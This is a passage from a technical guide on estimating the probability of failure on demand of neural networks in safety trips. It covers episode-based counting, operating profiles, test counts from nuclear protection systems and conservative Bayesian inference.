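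### A single input or a whole episode

Developers usually report accuracy per input. Suppose the packaging machine has a camera at its guard, and a network checks every image for a hand. The camera takes 30 images between the moment a hand enters and the last moment the machine can stop in time. One detection is enough to stop the machine. In tests, the network misses the hand in 5 per cent of images.

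If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the hand in all 30 images is 0.05³⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹, which is effectively zero. If the network instead misses every hand in a dark glove and no others, and 5 per cent of hands wear one, the probability is 0.05, although the miss rate per image is the same. If 1 per cent of hands go undetected in every image and the other misses are scattered, the probability is 0.01.

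A frozen network can be expected to make persistent errors, because consecutive images are nearly alike and the same input always gives the same output. The vessel's cold-start flaw is fully persistent. In the earlier example of a fast pressure rise, the trip has 45 seconds after 14 bar to start closing the valve, so a network that reads the sensors every 1.5 seconds has 30 chances to act in time. In a slow cold start, the network has more than 30 chances and misses all of them.

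Accuracy over all inputs is an even worse guide. The vessel has one overpressure in ten years, lasting about a minute. A program that always kept the feed open would be right 99.99998 per cent of the time but have a PFD of 1.

Per-input figures can also be too pessimistic, because scattered misses may do no harm. In the simulations of a car following another vehicle in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate above about 75 per cent did not prevent more collisions. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. In the scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) counts an error only if it persists in 10 of 15 images. At 30 images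 a second, 15 images cover the half-second that a car has to react.

Engineers can also start from the failure probability allowed per demand and work back to a figure per image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a network that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and warns the crew. The safety assessment allows two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The system gets 12 images of each sign and needs at least six detections to confirm it, so seven misses are a failure. If the network misses the sign in a fraction p of images, independently each time, then

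P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

This reaches the permitted 0.0002 when p is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 0.00005. So a network that misses one image in ten would be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. But if its errors were fully persistent, the same network would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate.

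Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, and so uses the independence assumption to set the requirement but not to verify that a system meets it. A developer who achieves 0.1 per image still has to test whole approaches to a sign. *The missing link* (2021), on automated driving, also connects errors in single images to hazardous sequences of errors, and allows the formula to differ between operating conditions because fog, for instance, may make misses last longer.

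A PFD should be measured over episodes, each running from the onset of the hazard until the system reaches its safe state or causes harm. The start of an episode must not depend on the network's output. The network has no setpoint to mark the demand, and it may rightly shut the feed early, perhaps at 12 bar. Suppose it misses one of ten real overpressures and also shuts the feed 90 times for no reason. Its PFD is 0.1, but if the engineers count every shutdown as a successful response to a demand, they will calculate 0.01. A workable rule is to count an event as a demand if the pressure reached 14 bar, or would have reached it had the feed stayed open, which a simulation can check.

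The episode also needs a defined end. If a half-blocked outlet pushes the pressure above 14 bar five times in an hour, five successful shutdowns are hardly better evidence than one.

The failure figure for the ordinary pressure controller is a rate, so engineers can instead count its hours of operation and the number of times it drives the pressure to 14 bar.

### What counts as a dangerous failure

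Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 overpressures with the network in the trip. In four of them it never shuts the feed. In six more it acts after the 45-second limit, but in three of these the pressure rises slowly enough for the valve to close before the vessel reaches 20 bar. The PFD depends on the definition of failure:

| Definition of failure | Failures per 1,000 | PFD | RRF |
|---|---|---|---|
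| The network never shuts the feed | 4 | 0.004 | 250 |
| The network acts after 45 seconds or never | 10 | 0.010 | 100 |
| Pressure reaches 20 bar, relief valve disabled | 7 | 0.007 | 143 |
| Pressure reaches 20 bar, relief valve working | 0.07 (expected) | 0.00007 | about 14,000 |

The first definition ignores late action. The second is easy to test but counts three harmless delays as failures. The third fits the purpose of the trip and gives the figure needed for the LOPA. Using the last would be a serious mistake because the LOPA already multiplies the trip's PFD by the relief valve's 0.01, so the analyst would take credit for the valve twice.

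A time limit has to come from the physics of the process. In Pai's example, the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the network can detect a sign from at most 85 metres, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. That leaves the network about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign. A correct detection after that is a failure.

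For a learned controller that adjusts a process continuously, a physical limit is often the only sensible way to define failure, because no single action is clearly wrong. Opening the feed valve to 42 per cent instead of 40 does no harm, but opening it slightly too far many times in a row can take the pressure to 14 bar. Because each action also changes the next readings, engineers cannot tell from recorded data where a different series of actions would have led. They have to run the controller in closed loop, on a simulator or a real plant.

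O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, judged a controller on whole runs of this kind. Their small network moved a simulated robot along a 50-inch line towards a goal, five inches forward or back each second, while an obstacle crossed its path. Each run lasted 100 seconds. Any collision was a *harmful failure*, and a run that missed the goal without a collision was a *task failure*. In 100,000 runs with random goals, obstacle speeds and start times, the network succeeded in 90.35 per cent, with 4.18 per cent task failures and 5.47 per cent harmful failures. If each run is a demand, the harmful failures give a PFD of about 0.055 and an RRF of about 18.

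Every collision happened when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away, so O'Brien and colleagues capped the goal distance given to the network at half an inch less than that. In 100,000 new runs, harmful failures fell to seven collisions, or 0.007 per cent, which gives an RRF of about 14,000. The success rate rose to 95.19 per cent because the network now waited for the obstacle to pass and then often moved beyond the goal it was given. But the new runs came from the same simulator and distribution as the runs used to choose the limit, so the figure may not hold for a robot in other surroundings. O'Brien and colleagues call the limit a safety function, although it only changes the controller's input and cannot bring the robot to a safe state.

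Engineers who can't run the whole system sometimes set a threshold for errors in single outputs. The direction of the error matters first. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) separates errors that make a dangerous situation look safe, such as a missed object, from errors that cause needless braking. The size of the error is harder to judge. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) concludes that no universal threshold exists for speed and position errors because their effect depends on the situation, though a position error of about a metre can already put a car in the wrong lane.

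A more recent approach scores errors by their consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates a missed object by the hardest braking the car would need to avoid it, and a false detection by the total speed lost to unnecessary braking. One phantom object lasted 19 seconds and called for only gentle braking, but the total loss of speed was 26 km/h. For the vessel, a similar score would be the highest pressure in each simulated overpressure. A run that peaks at 19.9 bar passes the test, but it should concern engineers far more than one that peaks at 14.5 bar.

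#### A safe range for each output

The IEC has a specification for sensors that protect people, IEC TS 62998-1, which allows for varying measurement errors. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, proposed applying it to learned components. They define a failure as an output outside a safe range. If P is the probability of staying within the range and demands arrive at a rate D, dangerous failures occur at a rate of D × (1 − P). To keep this below the permitted PFH, L, the component needs

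P > 1 − L/D

This product, unlike the product of demand rate and PFDavg for hardware, is valid even when demands are frequent, because a flaw in the network causes a miss every time the triggering situation arises until someone changes the network.

For SIL 3, Morikawa and Matsubara take a minimum P of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ from the specification. With L at the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, this corresponds to four demands an hour. If an engineer counted ten readings a second as separate demands, the permitted failure probability per demand would drop to about 3 × 10⁻¹², so the formula is usable only after someone has defined what counts as one demand.

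Morikawa and Matsubara illustrate the method with a network that measures distance with normally distributed errors, but they report no experiment. If only overestimates are dangerous, a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to errors more than about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, where no realistic test would provide data. They consider the method practical but list the lack of experience with it as a difficulty.

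#### Who judges the result

Any definition of failure needs a way to decide whether a response was correct, which software testers call an *oracle*. In a closed-loop simulation, the oracle is the simulated pressure, and if the simulated valve closes faster than the real one, some actions that would be too late in the real plant will pass. For images and recorded events, people usually supply the correct answers. Suppose they wrongly mark five of 1,000 real overpressures as harmless. A network trained on similar labels may make the same five errors, and the test would then show no failures even though the true PFD is 0.005.

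### Building the operating profile

A single vessel has too few overpressures to show how often each kind occurs, but a company with 1,000 similar vessels records about 100 a year. Those records cover the common kinds. The hazard analysis adds causes that have not yet led to an overpressure, with an estimated frequency for each. Simulation then turns each cause into many sequences of sensor readings by varying the weather, the gas flow and the state of the plant. The share of each kind of demand is its frequency divided by the total frequency of all kinds.

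The rounded frequencies in a LOPA can distort these shares. Suppose controller failures and blocked outlets each cause 0.02 overpressures a year, and the network misses 2 per cent of the blocked outlets and nothing else. Its PFD is 0.01. If the LOPA uses the standard 0.1 failures a year for the controller, blocked outlets make up only a sixth of demands, and the calculated PFD falls to 0.0033. The predicted number of missed demands is still correct, at 0.0004 a year, because the higher demand rate cancels the lower PFD. The error appears when someone quotes the 0.0033 alone or combines it with a different demand rate.

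Test accuracy rarely reflects the operational profile, because developers tend to collect similar amounts of data for every category. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) suggest building a separate dataset from the history of similar products, scaled by experts and supplemented by simulation. This dataset needs no labels, which saves much of the cost.

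Rare situations are best tested more often than they occur, with the results then weighted by their actual frequency. A set of 250 tests that followed the vessel's profile would be expected to include only one slow cold start, and would have a 37 per cent chance of including none. If the engineers instead simulate 250 overpressures of each of the four kinds, the network fails on all 250 slow cold starts. Multiplying that failure rate of 1 by the slow cold starts' share of 0.004 gives the correct PFD of 0.004.

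The PFD estimate now depends on the weight given to slow cold starts. If they are three times as common as assumed, the network's PFD is also three times as high. An error in the share of controller failures would hardly matter, because the network handles those correctly. Engineers should therefore spend most of their effort on estimating the weights of situations in which the network fails.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this kind of weighting. They divided the possible combinations of goal, speed and start time into 1,000 regions and measured the failure rate in each. They used these rates to predict results for four other profiles, such as one with slower obstacles and more distant goals. The predictions were within 2 percentage points of the results of 100,000 new runs for each profile. That accuracy is good for a success rate, but the vessel's whole PFD budget is 1 percentage point.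 The method also requires that engineers know both profiles, that the three variables fully determine the outcome, and that every region contains at least one test.

The collision rate depends strongly on the profile. All the collisions in the original tests occurred in the 23 per cent of runs with goals of 38.47 inches or more. A robot given only such goals would collide in about 24 per cent of runs.

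#### Splitting the inputs into cells

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, treat each camera image as a demand and equate the network's expected error rate under the profile with its PFD. A year later, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, described the error rate per input only as "similar to" a PFD, and proposed a way to estimate it. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

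p = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

where wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gets an input from that cell wrong.

Their main example classifies points in a square into two groups. The square has 62,500 cells, small enough that each should contain points of only one group. The density of the existing data gives each cell's weight, and random points from the cell give its error rate. The estimate was 0.0049, compared with 0.0030 when every cell had the same weight, because the errors lay mostly where the data were dense.

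The ordinary test error was 0.018. If the test points followed the profile, this figure and the 0.0049 estimate the same probability, yet they differ by a factor of almost four. One possible reason is that the method takes the network's own majority output as correct where a cell contains no data. If no recorded slow cold start fell in the relevant cells, the vessel's network would output "keep the feed open" throughout them, and the method would find almost no errors. Zhao and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong for cells without data and suggest asking people to label them.

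The published upper confidence limit of 0.004899 also looks too low. With the listed variance of 0.000004, the paper's formula gives about 0.0088. The published limit could be correct if the variance column contains standard deviations.

With a dozen sensors there would be too many cells to examine. For images, Zhao and colleagues used a second network to compress each one to 8 or 16 numbers and examined only the cells with the highest weights. Their estimates were 0.037 for handwritten digits, compared with an ordinary test error of 0.024, and 0.234 for small photographs, compared with 0.085.

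Dong and colleagues replaced the highest-weight cells with a random sample, and tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs. They also built a fault tree that links a misclassified object to the loss of a safe distance. But they estimated only classification errors and left detection timing and object tracking for later work, so the result is still an error rate per image, which could be far above or below the PFD.

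### Demands outside the profile

Some real demands will be of a kind that the profile leaves out. If their share is g, then

PFD = (1 − g) × p_inside + g × p_outside

Tests provide information only about p_inside. Suppose 1 per cent of real demands lie outside the tested profile and the network fails on half of them. The second term is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the PFD is at least 0.005 and the RRF at most 200, even if the network passed every test. Adding the hardware's PFD of 0.0044 reduces the maximum RRF of the vessel's trip to 106.

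| Share of demands outside the profile | Highest RRF if the network fails on half | Highest RRF if it fails on all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 200 | 100 |
| 5% | 40 | 20 |

A cautious engineer would use the last column. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues offer the option of testing only the cells that hold, say, 99 per cent of the weight and assuming that the network is always wrong in the rest. On the vessel, that assumption would use up the entire PFD budget of 0.01.

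The share g is hard to estimate. If 1 per cent of overpressures are of a kind nobody has listed, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 recorded overpressures include none of them. The share can also grow when the plant changes. People who have operated the vessel may remember unusual events that the records omit, which is a good reason to involve them in the hazard analysis.

Pai wants the system's architecture to ensure that the network receives only inputs of the kind its developers considered. On the vessel, simple logic could shut off the feed whenever a reading leaves the tested range. This would turn some unforeseen demands into safe shutdowns, but it would also cause more false trips. It would still miss unusual combinations of ordinary readings, such as those in a slow cold start, when every sensor may be within its normal range.

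## Estimating failure probability from tests

Once engineers have defined a demand and a failure, they can test the network on many overpressures and count how often it leaves the feed open. The vessel's hardware accounts for 0.0044 of the permitted failure probability of 0.01, so the network may fail on at most 0.0056 of demands, or about one in 180.

### How many demands without a failure

Suppose the network fails on each demand with probability p, whatever happened on the others. The probability that it passes n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers choose n large enough that a network with a PFD of p or worse would probably have failed at least once. If C is the confidence they want, such as 0.95, then

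(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a PFD below 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, this gives 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the network must handle 299 demands without a failure. The last column of the table gives the number of demands needed if the network fails on one of them.

| PFD below | 70% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 95%, with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
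| 0.1 | 12 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 120 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 1,204 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | 12,040 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

For small p, about 3/p failure-free demands are needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below p, and about 4.6/p are needed for 99 per cent confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give these rounded figures for each SIL band because they found the guidance in IEC 61508 sparse and sometimes misleading.

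Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the trip meets the vessel's limit of 0.0056 takes 534 demands without a failure. With one overpressure every ten years, a single vessel would take 5,340 years to reach that number. A company with 1,000 such vessels would need a little over five years, and would be relying on an unproven trip during that time. In practice, the demands have to come from a simulator or a test rig.

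A network that meets the limit can easily fail this test. The network with the cold-start flaw has a PFD of 0.004, which is within the limit, but it has only a 12 per cent chance of handling all 534 demands without a failure. A network would need a PFD of about 0.0002, nearly 30 times lower than the limit, to have a 90 per cent chance of passing. Developers can make an acceptable network more likely to pass by planning a longer test that permits a few failures.

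For a controller in continuous use, the engineers count hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate r, the controller runs for a time t without one with probability exp(−rt), so

t ≥ −ln(1 − C) / r

Demonstrating a PFH below 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95 per cent confidence takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or some 3,400 years on one unit. A thousand units could accumulate that in about 3.4 years if they all ran the same software in the same kind of service.

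Such totals can mislead. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants SIL 3 for an operating system because it has run for 100 million hours without failing, over three times the required number. They reject the claim because everything the system receives between start-up and shutdown is in effect one long input, which rarely recurs. They conclude that the claim would hold only if the future inputs were exactly the recorded ones. That seems too strict, because a sample can represent a distribution even if none of its inputs recur. But the client would still need evidence that the old and new uses draw their inputs from the same distribution, which a total of hours does not provide.

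### When a test fails

One failure doesn't rule out a claim, but it makes the claim more expensive. The engineers now need the probability of at most one failure in n demands to be small:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

One failure raises the number of tests needed to claim a PFD below 0.01 from 299 to 473. If the engineers stop at 299 tests with one failure, they can only claim a PFD below about 0.016.

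Testers also have to decide before they start how many demands to run and how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan 299 demands with no failures allowed, see one failure, and then extend the test to 473 demands with one failure allowed. A network with a PFD of exactly 0.01 now has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

Most developers would prefer to fix the fault. Suppose the network misses a slow cold start on demand 200, and the engineers retrain it with more cold starts and resume at demand 201. The old network produced the 199 successes, and the new one may fail on demands the old one handled. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about ordinary programs. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the only way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the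 program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the fix. Retraining is harder to review than a fix to ordinary code, where a reviewer can see which lines changed.

The count must therefore restart from zero, with new demands. If the engineers add the failed demand to the training data and then repeat the old test, a pass mainly shows that the network has learned the test. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes a case of good practice from EDF Energy, which operates Britain's nuclear power stations. A device meant to raise an alarm when strain in a structure changes quickly missed some changes just beyond the limit. The cause was an undocumented feature that rounded a time setting down to the nearest five seconds. The engineers changed the configuration and ran a new set of more than 3,000 tests, with no failures.

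Starting afresh can also mislead when retraining takes little effort. If a team produces 20 networks that all have a PFD of 0.01 and tests each on 299 new demands, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes without a failure. A report of only the last test would then be very weak evidence, so the team should record every attempt.

Deciding whether a test result counts as a failure sometimes takes judgement. Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen (1997), in *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems*, a study for the Finnish nuclear regulator, consider a test in which the software follows its specification but the specification is wrong. They would probably count this as a failure, because it casts doubt on the whole development process. The equivalent for a network is a wrong label in the training data. A failure caused by a wrong label should also count, because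 the vessel ruptures even if the network learned the label correctly.

### What the count assumes

The formula is simple because it assumes that the demands are independent and come from the operating profile, that every result is judged correctly, and that the tested system is the one that goes into service. Running 534 demands in a simulator is easy, but simulated tests can easily violate all of these assumptions.

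Test runs are not independent when a simulator produces many near-copies of the same scenario. Suppose engineers take 100 basic overpressure scenarios and vary each one slightly 30 times. The resulting 3,000 runs would support a PFD of 0.001 if they were independent. But if all 30 variations of each scenario always gave the same result, the runs would amount to 100 tests, which support a PFD of only about 0.03.

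Errors in the profile can also affect a network more than a simple threshold rule. Real transmitters have noise, drift and small delays that a simulator may leave out. These hardly affect a rule that shuts the feed above 14 bar, but a network may have learned to rely on the smoothness of simulated readings. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future distribution of inputs be identical to the tested one. As an example of hidden dependence, they describe software that soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a jammer, although its developers had been sure that it did not use satellite positioning.

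If the pass/fail check misses some failures, the tests support a proportionally weaker claim. For example, if a simulated valve closed too fast and this hid half of all failures, 299 passes would support a PFD of 0.02 instead of 0.01. More runs on the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

Keeping the system unchanged between testing and service requires more than keeping the same weights. The plant's processor may round numbers more coarsely than the computer used for the tests, or a policy that chose its actions partly at random in training may choose them differently in service. Some networks also have a memory that carries over from one moment to the next. The simulator probably clears that memory before each run, whereas on the real vessel it has built up over months of quiet operation. Ladkin and Littlewood require that software begin each demand in a defined initial state, or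 that the engineers recognise and exclude every case in which it doesn't. A designer could clear the network's memory at fixed intervals, or the engineers could begin each simulated demand with a realistic period of normal operation.

### Tests of nuclear protection systems

The nuclear industry has the most experience of counting demands in this way. The Sizewell B reactor in England has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one that does not use computers, according to a 1991 ministerial answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*. The inspectors would not consent to the use of the software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes part of that case, a programme of tests on a representative set of the equipment using a purpose-built harness from Rolls-Royce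 and Associates.

That experience helped to shape a later, better-documented plan in EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report for the UK version of the EPR reactor. The report proposes 50,000 tests on the final software of the reactor protection system. If none failed, the tests would support a PFD of 0.0001 at 99 per cent confidence, for which the formula requires 46,050. The companies estimated the time needed for the test system and the simulated plant faults partly from the work at Sizewell B. For a less critical system with a target of 0.01, they proposed 500 tests, slightly more than the 459 required. They excluded the operators' display system because they considered statistical testing impractical for an interface in continuous use.

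*GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-CI-02*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, records a proposal for 5,000 tests on the real equipment, with 50,000 on a simulator as a possible research activity, and asks the companies to better define the number of tests. If no test fails, 5,000 tests support a PFD of only about 0.0009 at 99 per cent confidence, which is about nine times the claimed value.

Completed tests have mostly supported more modest figures. Kuball reports that tests of motor protection relays demonstrated a PFD better than 0.01 "with high confidence". The work cost £50,000 to £70,000. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six more, although the pandemic extended the project to two years. The test profile gave each of four protection functions a weight of 0.25, which looks more like a convenient assumption than a record of how often each one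 acts.

For the strain alarm, the engineers couldn't run enough test demands on the whole chain of two devices, so they set a stricter target for each device than for the chain and ran about 3,000 tests on each. In another case, they replaced the controller of a steam relief valve and tested the new one against a model and the old controller. The tests revealed a configuration error, and after the engineers corrected it, all the tests passed. In these cases, finding configuration errors was arguably as valuable as estimating the PFD.

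### Adding what engineers believed beforehand

The 95 per cent in the table means that *if* the PFD were 0.01 or worse, the system would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Ladkin and Littlewood describe it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the requirement, and most engineers read it that way. But that is a different claim, which also requires a view on how likely the various values of the PFD were before the test.

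In Bayesian inference, the assessor treats the PFD as uncertain and describes it with a *prior distribution* based on the evidence available before the test, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains. The assessor then multiplies the prior probability of each possible PFD by the probability that a system with that PFD would pass the test, and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the *posterior distribution*.

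If the assessor considers every PFD from zero to one equally likely beforehand, the result after n failure-free demands is

P(PFD ≤ p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹

After 299 demands, the probability of a PFD below 0.01 is 95.1 per cent, almost the same as in the classical calculation. Other priors give quite different answers from the same test:

| Prior belief about the network | Probability of a PFD below 0.01 after 299 passes |
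|---|---|
| 50% that it never fails, otherwise every PFD equally likely | 99.98% |
| Every PFD equally likely | 95.1% |
| 90% that its PFD is 0.012, 10% that it is 0.001 | 75% |

The last row might describe a team whose earlier networks nearly all turned out slightly too unreliable, so an honest assessor would need many more tests. Korhonen and colleagues note that the prior's influence fades with enough observations, but a safety function rarely gets that many. Zhao and colleagues warn that even standard "neutral" priors contain unjustified assumptions, which can make the result dangerously optimistic when a system has few or no failures.

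### The limits argued in the early 1990s

The strongest case against relying on tests concerned requirements far stricter than the vessel's. Civil aircraft regulators wanted fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who begins with no useful knowledge about a program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it survives a further time t is then

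t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has watched a system run perfectly for 1,000 hours can expect an even chance that it will last another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours, the observer must first watch a billion hours of perfect operation. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million must in essence believe before the test that the system will last a million hours.

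They then considered where such a strong belief could come from, including a good development method. If a method has succeeded in all of n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, so the eleventh system has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. Formal proofs are another possible source, but they can contain mistakes, and they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings that may be wrong.

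Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, and later fixes improve reliability less. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli (1991; longer version 1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. They also extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions. If the trend continued, the program would need 17 corrections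 to reach the target, and the last one alone would take 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed.

The failure probability of a redundant system can be calculated from tests of its individual programs if they fail independently. If three programs each fail independently once in a million executions, and a voter takes the majority result every second, the system's hourly failure probability is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 0.01. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could establish independence by experiment, because joint failures would have to be at least as rare as failures of the whole system. The same objection applies to three networks trained on the same data, probably with more force.

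Some engineers concluded from these arguments that probabilities for design faults are a waste of effort. Others defended DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, arguing that certification has to rest on good practice if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept neither view. If the evidence supports only limited confidence, they want the probability to reflect that, so that society can decide whether to accept the risk. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what an assessor can claim, such as the 10⁻⁴ often attributed to them. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests.

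Computers have since made larger numbers of tests practical. If each test takes a minute, 50,000 tests take 35 days on one machine and about eight hours on 100. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* raises the possibility of running very large numbers of tests at once on simulated hardware. Littlewood and Strigini agree that this helps, but note that the test equipment and the means of judging the results then become the main sources of doubt. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator hides a serious flaw, running ten million simulated overpressures does not reduce that chance.

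Requirements have also grown stricter. Littlewood and Strigini compare the PFD of 10⁻⁷ needed for Sizewell B's protection with the 10⁻⁹ proposed for the UK EPR. These figures presumably cover the primary and backup systems together, because demonstrating even 10⁻⁷ would require 30 million failure-free tests. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly for validation at SIL 4, where it is hardest to complete. The vessel needs only 534 demands, so the number of tests is not the main problem there.

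### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, but may be able to defend one statement about it. A typical statement, from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), is that an engineer is 90 per cent confident that the probability of catastrophic failure from some unsafe state is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors are consistent with such a statement, and in *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) the assessor uses whichever gives the worst result. Zhao and colleagues trace the method to a 2011 paper by Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo and others. Strigini and Povyakalo later used it to predict the chance of surviving a given number of future demands.

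Suppose the vessel's team has good results from earlier networks and is 70 per cent confident that the new network's PFD is at most 0.001. The team says nothing about the other 30 per cent. It then runs 534 failure-free demands and wants to know how confident it can be that the PFD is within the limit of 0.0056.

The worst prior makes the good networks as likely as possible to fail the test and the bad ones as likely as possible to pass. It therefore puts the whole 70 per cent at exactly 0.001, the least reliable value the statement allows. The remaining 30 per cent goes just above 0.0056, where a network is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing unnoticed. The chances of passing are

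good network: 0.999⁵³⁴ = 0.586

bad network: 0.9944⁵³⁴ = 0.050

and the confidence after the test is

(0.7 × 0.586) / (0.7 × 0.586 + 0.3 × 0.050) = 0.965

So the team can be at least 96.5 per cent confident, whatever the rest of its prior looks like. The same calculation gives the number of failure-free demands needed for 95 per cent:

| Prior confidence in a PFD of at most 0.001 | Failure-free demands needed |
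|---|---|
| 30% | 822 |
| 50% | 638 |
| 70% | 455 |
| 90% | 162 |

The classical calculation requires 534 tests, so this prior reduces the number only if the team's initial confidence is above about 62 per cent. At 95 per cent the team would need no tests at all, so an outsider would have good reason to examine how it arrived at that figure. If the team makes no prior statement, the worst-case prior puts all the probability on a failure probability just above 0.0056, and no number of successful tests would change the result.

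A LOPA multiplies the frequency of demands by a single probability and does not use a confidence level. The natural choice for that probability is the average PFD over all the values the team still considers possible. For the 70 per cent statement and 534 passes, the worst possible average is about 0.0013, which comes from a different worst prior, with the 30 per cent at about 0.003. Adding the hardware's 0.0044 gives the trip an RRF of about 175, comfortably above the target. Using the limit of 0.0056 instead of this average would give an RRF of 100.

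The worst prior is an odd belief, since no engineer thinks a network's PFD must be either exactly 0.001 or just above 0.0056. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls such priors "degenerate" and notes that they may only approximate the assessor's statement, though as closely as desired. It also shows that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior. In the vessel example, suppose the team can justify splitting the remaining 30 per cent into 20 per cent for PFDs between 0.001 and 0.0056 and 10 per cent for anything higher. Its confidence after 534 passes then rises from 96.5 to 98.8 per cent.

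### From ordinary software to networks

The 2020 framework by Zhao and colleagues applies this method to neural networks with frozen weights. The developers use evidence from design, training and verification to justify a partial prior, then update it with failure-free operation or field tests. The prior can be, for example, a limit on the average PFD, a confidence that the PFD is below some value, or a confidence that the network never fails.

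The last form works better for ordinary software than for networks. Littlewood and Strigini see careful development as evidence that a program may contain no faults. Zhao and colleagues apply this idea to networks by splitting a network's error into three parts. The first comes from ambiguity in the problem, such as images that people label differently, and no network can remove it. The second arises because the chosen type of network cannot represent the best possible rule, and the third because training does not find the best weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers might gain some confidence that the last two are zero. That seems optimistic for a network with a dozen sensors and a finite set of examples, because developers could not easily tell whether training had found the best weights for conditions missing from the data.

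The worked example uses a confidence limit instead. A verification program checks that the network's answer stays the same within a set distance of each known example. If these checked regions cover all but a fraction e of the operating profile, the error rate should be at most e. However, the program may have a bug, or the correct answer may change within a region, so the developers estimate the probability that the whole argument is sound and use it as the prior confidence.

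The example has a single input, so a few regions can cover most of its range. With 12 sensors, a region that spans a tenth of each sensor's range covers only one part in 10¹² of all combinations of readings. Real overpressures occupy a small part of that space, which helps, but to support the prior used above, the team would have to show that its regions cover all but one in a thousand of those overpressures. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to set the confidence in the argument, and they left full case studies for later. Engineers can therefore use the framework once they have a prior, but they get little help from it in finding one.

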